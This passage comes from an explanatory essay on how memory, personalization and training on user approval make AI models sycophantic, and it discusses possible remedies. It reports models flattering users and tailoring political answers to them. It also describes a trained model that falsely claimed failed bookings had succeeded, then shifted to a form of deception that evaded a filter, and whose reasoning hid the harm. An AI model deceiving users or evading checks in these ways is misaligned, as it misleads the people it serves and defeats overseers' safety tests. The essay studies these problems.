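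The results were different for politics, where the researchers asked two models to explain one policy that the US government could adopt on each of ten topics, with and without the student's conversations. Students then rated how close each answer was to their own views. Including the conversations alone made no significant difference. But when a model could describe a student's politics very accurately, its answers were rated about a quarter to half a point closer to that student's views, on a four-point scale, than when it could infer nothing about their politics.

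As in the bypass example, the model is selecting among true answers. On election integrity, one answer proposed photo identification for voters and another proposed paper ballots. Both can be accurate, but a model that knows the user can pick the one they already favor. An audit that averaged over all users might find no political lean, because the answers would shift left for some people and right for others.

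Jain and colleagues showed that memory can make a model more agreeable, but they did not measure how its answers affected the students. Cheng and colleagues showed that agreeable answers can affect people. Neither study tested the whole sequence, from memory to more agreeable answers to effects on people. A company could test it by turning memory on for a random half of its new users and asking both halves about their decisions and relationships some months later.

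### Whether memory causes agreement or reveals it

A supporter of the target explanation can accept all of these results and still blame training. Keeping a model unchanged during an experiment rules out only new training as a cause, and the models that Jain and colleagues tested had already been trained to match human preferences. If that earlier training taught them to please people, a memory profile might only give them more opportunities to do so.

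The differences between models partly support this reading. The same kind of memory profile raised agreement by 45 points in Gemini and had no significant effect in GPT 5.1, so the effect of memory depends on how developers built the model. But this doesn't show that training on approval caused the difference. Williams and colleagues note that it is still unclear how much sycophancy comes from that stage and how much comes from the text a model first learns to predict. A model could learn sycophancy from that text because people also flatter each other in writing and adjust what they say to people they know.

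Developers could separate these explanations with a fairly simple experiment. OpenAI, for example, first trains its models on examples of ideal responses and then uses reinforcement learning with rewards that include whether users like the answers. The company could give the same questions, with and without memory, to a copy of a model from before the second stage and a copy from after it. The second stage would explain the effect if memory raised agreement only in the later copy, but not if it raised agreement equally in both.

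Even then, a user who turned memory off would get fewer sycophantic answers. The experiment would show which remedy is more likely to last. If training is responsible, limiting memory doesn't remove the model's tendency toward sycophancy, which could reappear whenever something else in the conversation reveals what the user wants to hear.

### Advertising and time spent

Companies' stated goals for their products also affect what assistants are likely to become. In January 2026, OpenAI published principles for advertising in ChatGPT, promising that ads would not influence answers, that users could turn off personalization, and that it would not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT. It then began to test ads on its free tier and on Go, a cheap paid tier. OpenAI says free users can opt out of ads in exchange for fewer messages a day.

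The promise about time spent addresses the most familiar fear about feeds, but it doesn't cover other measures of engagement. People who consult an assistant ten times a day for a minute each time rely on it heavily but spend little time on it. OpenAI's 2025 account of how it tests new models lists "usage patterns" as a measure, along with ratings and side-by-side preferences. A company can keep its promise about time and still favor a version that people come to rely on more.

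Keeping ads out of answers would prevent the most obvious abuse, an assistant recommending whatever an advertiser pays for, but memory could still influence which ads people see. The website The Context (2026) reports that OpenAI uses past chats and memory to match ads to users, and points out that outsiders can't check whether the ad system is separate from the model that writes the answers. If the report is right, the ads people see depend partly on notes they never asked ChatGPT to save.

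Assistants can also draw on information from outside the chat. Jain and colleagues note that Google's Gemini can use a person's web search history, and that Meta's AI app uses their activity on Facebook and Instagram. An assistant built this way could treat interests as facts about the user even when a feed helped create them.

### Changing what companies reward

Under the target explanation, the remedy is to change the reward. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* to change the model's training and standing instructions to steer it away from sycophancy. It later said it would add tests for sycophancy and block a release over the model's behavior even if users seemed to like the model. These changes are sensible, but outsiders can't easily tell how well they work. GPT 5.1, released later that year, was the only model in Jain and colleagues' experiment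 that neither real conversations nor memory profiles made significantly more agreeable. That is encouraging, though its agreement rate without any context was still 41%.

Tests for sycophancy need to include memory. Gemini's sycophancy rate was about 30% without memory and about 75% with a memory profile. The tests also need to measure results separately for different kinds of users. In the experiment where 2% of users were susceptible, Williams and colleagues found that the trained model scored no worse on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity than it had before training.

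Williams and colleagues also tried mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data, but this helped less than they had hoped. Even when these examples made up three quarters of the data, they did little to reduce the harmful behavior, though they improved the model's scores on safety tests. A company could therefore become more confident in a model that was still harmful.

The second safeguard was to have another language model remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking experiment the model's deception shifted from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded to discouraging people from booking, which the filter was less likely to catch. Reading the trained models' reasoning would not have been a reliable check either, because in it the models nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user.

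Paid raters may be a safer source of approval than users. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the rater who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. By the same logic, a company that wanted to keep training on users' ratings could remove memory from the training conversations. The model would then have less information for matching types of flattery to types of user, although people reveal a lot about themselves within a single conversation. None of the experiments tested removing memory in this way.

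A company could also ask people a month later whether the advice had helped. This would catch some bad advice, such as a false claim that a flight was booked. It would work less well for advice about a quarrel, because someone the assistant convinced they were right may still think so a month later and rate the advice highly. Carroll and colleagues' example of Bob has the same difficulty, since the system changes the person whose judgment it depends on.

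### Changing what assistants remember and show

If the channel is the problem, the most direct remedy is to limit memory. The evidence suggests that this would make some assistants less agreeable, but only down to the 30% to 73% rates that Jain and colleagues measured without context. It would also remove much of what makes memory useful, since a person with a nut allergy, for example, would have to mention it every time they asked for a recipe.

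A more selective approach would keep the stored facts and change the instruction to personalize. If that instruction causes most of the increase in sycophancy, an assistant could remember a user's allergy and still ignore the user's personality when asked who was at fault in an argument. Jain and colleagues recommend that systems be designed to use only the details relevant to the task, but they haven't tested whether this reduces sycophancy.

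Users can also keep information from entering memory. Dash and colleagues trained models to rewrite questions to reveal less about the person asking. For example, "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes a general question about strategies for quitting. Over 94% of the rewritten questions did not link sensitive information to the user. The researchers checked whether the questions kept their meaning, but that check doesn't show that people would get equally useful answers.

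Rewriting might also reduce sycophancy. Jain and colleagues cite earlier work that found models agree more with beliefs stated in the first person than in the third. Someone who asks whether "a guest" was wrong to bring meat to a vegan dinner may therefore get a franker answer than someone who asks about themselves.

Showing people what the assistant remembers is the remedy that has gone furthest in practice. Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier* describes a summary of ChatGPT's memory that users can read and correct, and a feature that lists the information behind a personalized answer. These should help people find mistakes and delete things they consider private. But the list doesn't show how the answer would have differed without that information. For example, a user may learn that ChatGPT took their politics into account without learning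 which policies it left out.

An assistant could show how memory affects its answer by giving a second answer that doesn't use memory. When Jain and colleagues showed students political answers with and without their context, the students rated the two differently in 48% of cases, so people can often notice a difference if they see both. It is uncertain whether noticing the difference would protect them. In Epstein and Robertson's experiments on search engines, warnings about bias reduced its effect on voters but did not eliminate it.

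Offering several answers would also restore some of the choice that people have with a list. Jain and colleagues suggest that an assistant asked about a quarrel could explain both why the user might have been wrong and why they might not have been. The assistant would still have some influence, because it would choose which answers to include and which to put first. People might also just pick the answer that agrees with them.

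Offering users several answers may reduce an assistant's influence on them, but training on their choices could undo that benefit. OpenAI already uses people's preferences between two answers to evaluate new models. If a company offered a frank answer and a flattering one, then trained its next model on which one people chose, the users who preferred flattery would teach the assistant to flatter everyone else. Companies that offer several answers for this reason would need to keep users' choices out of the assistant's training.
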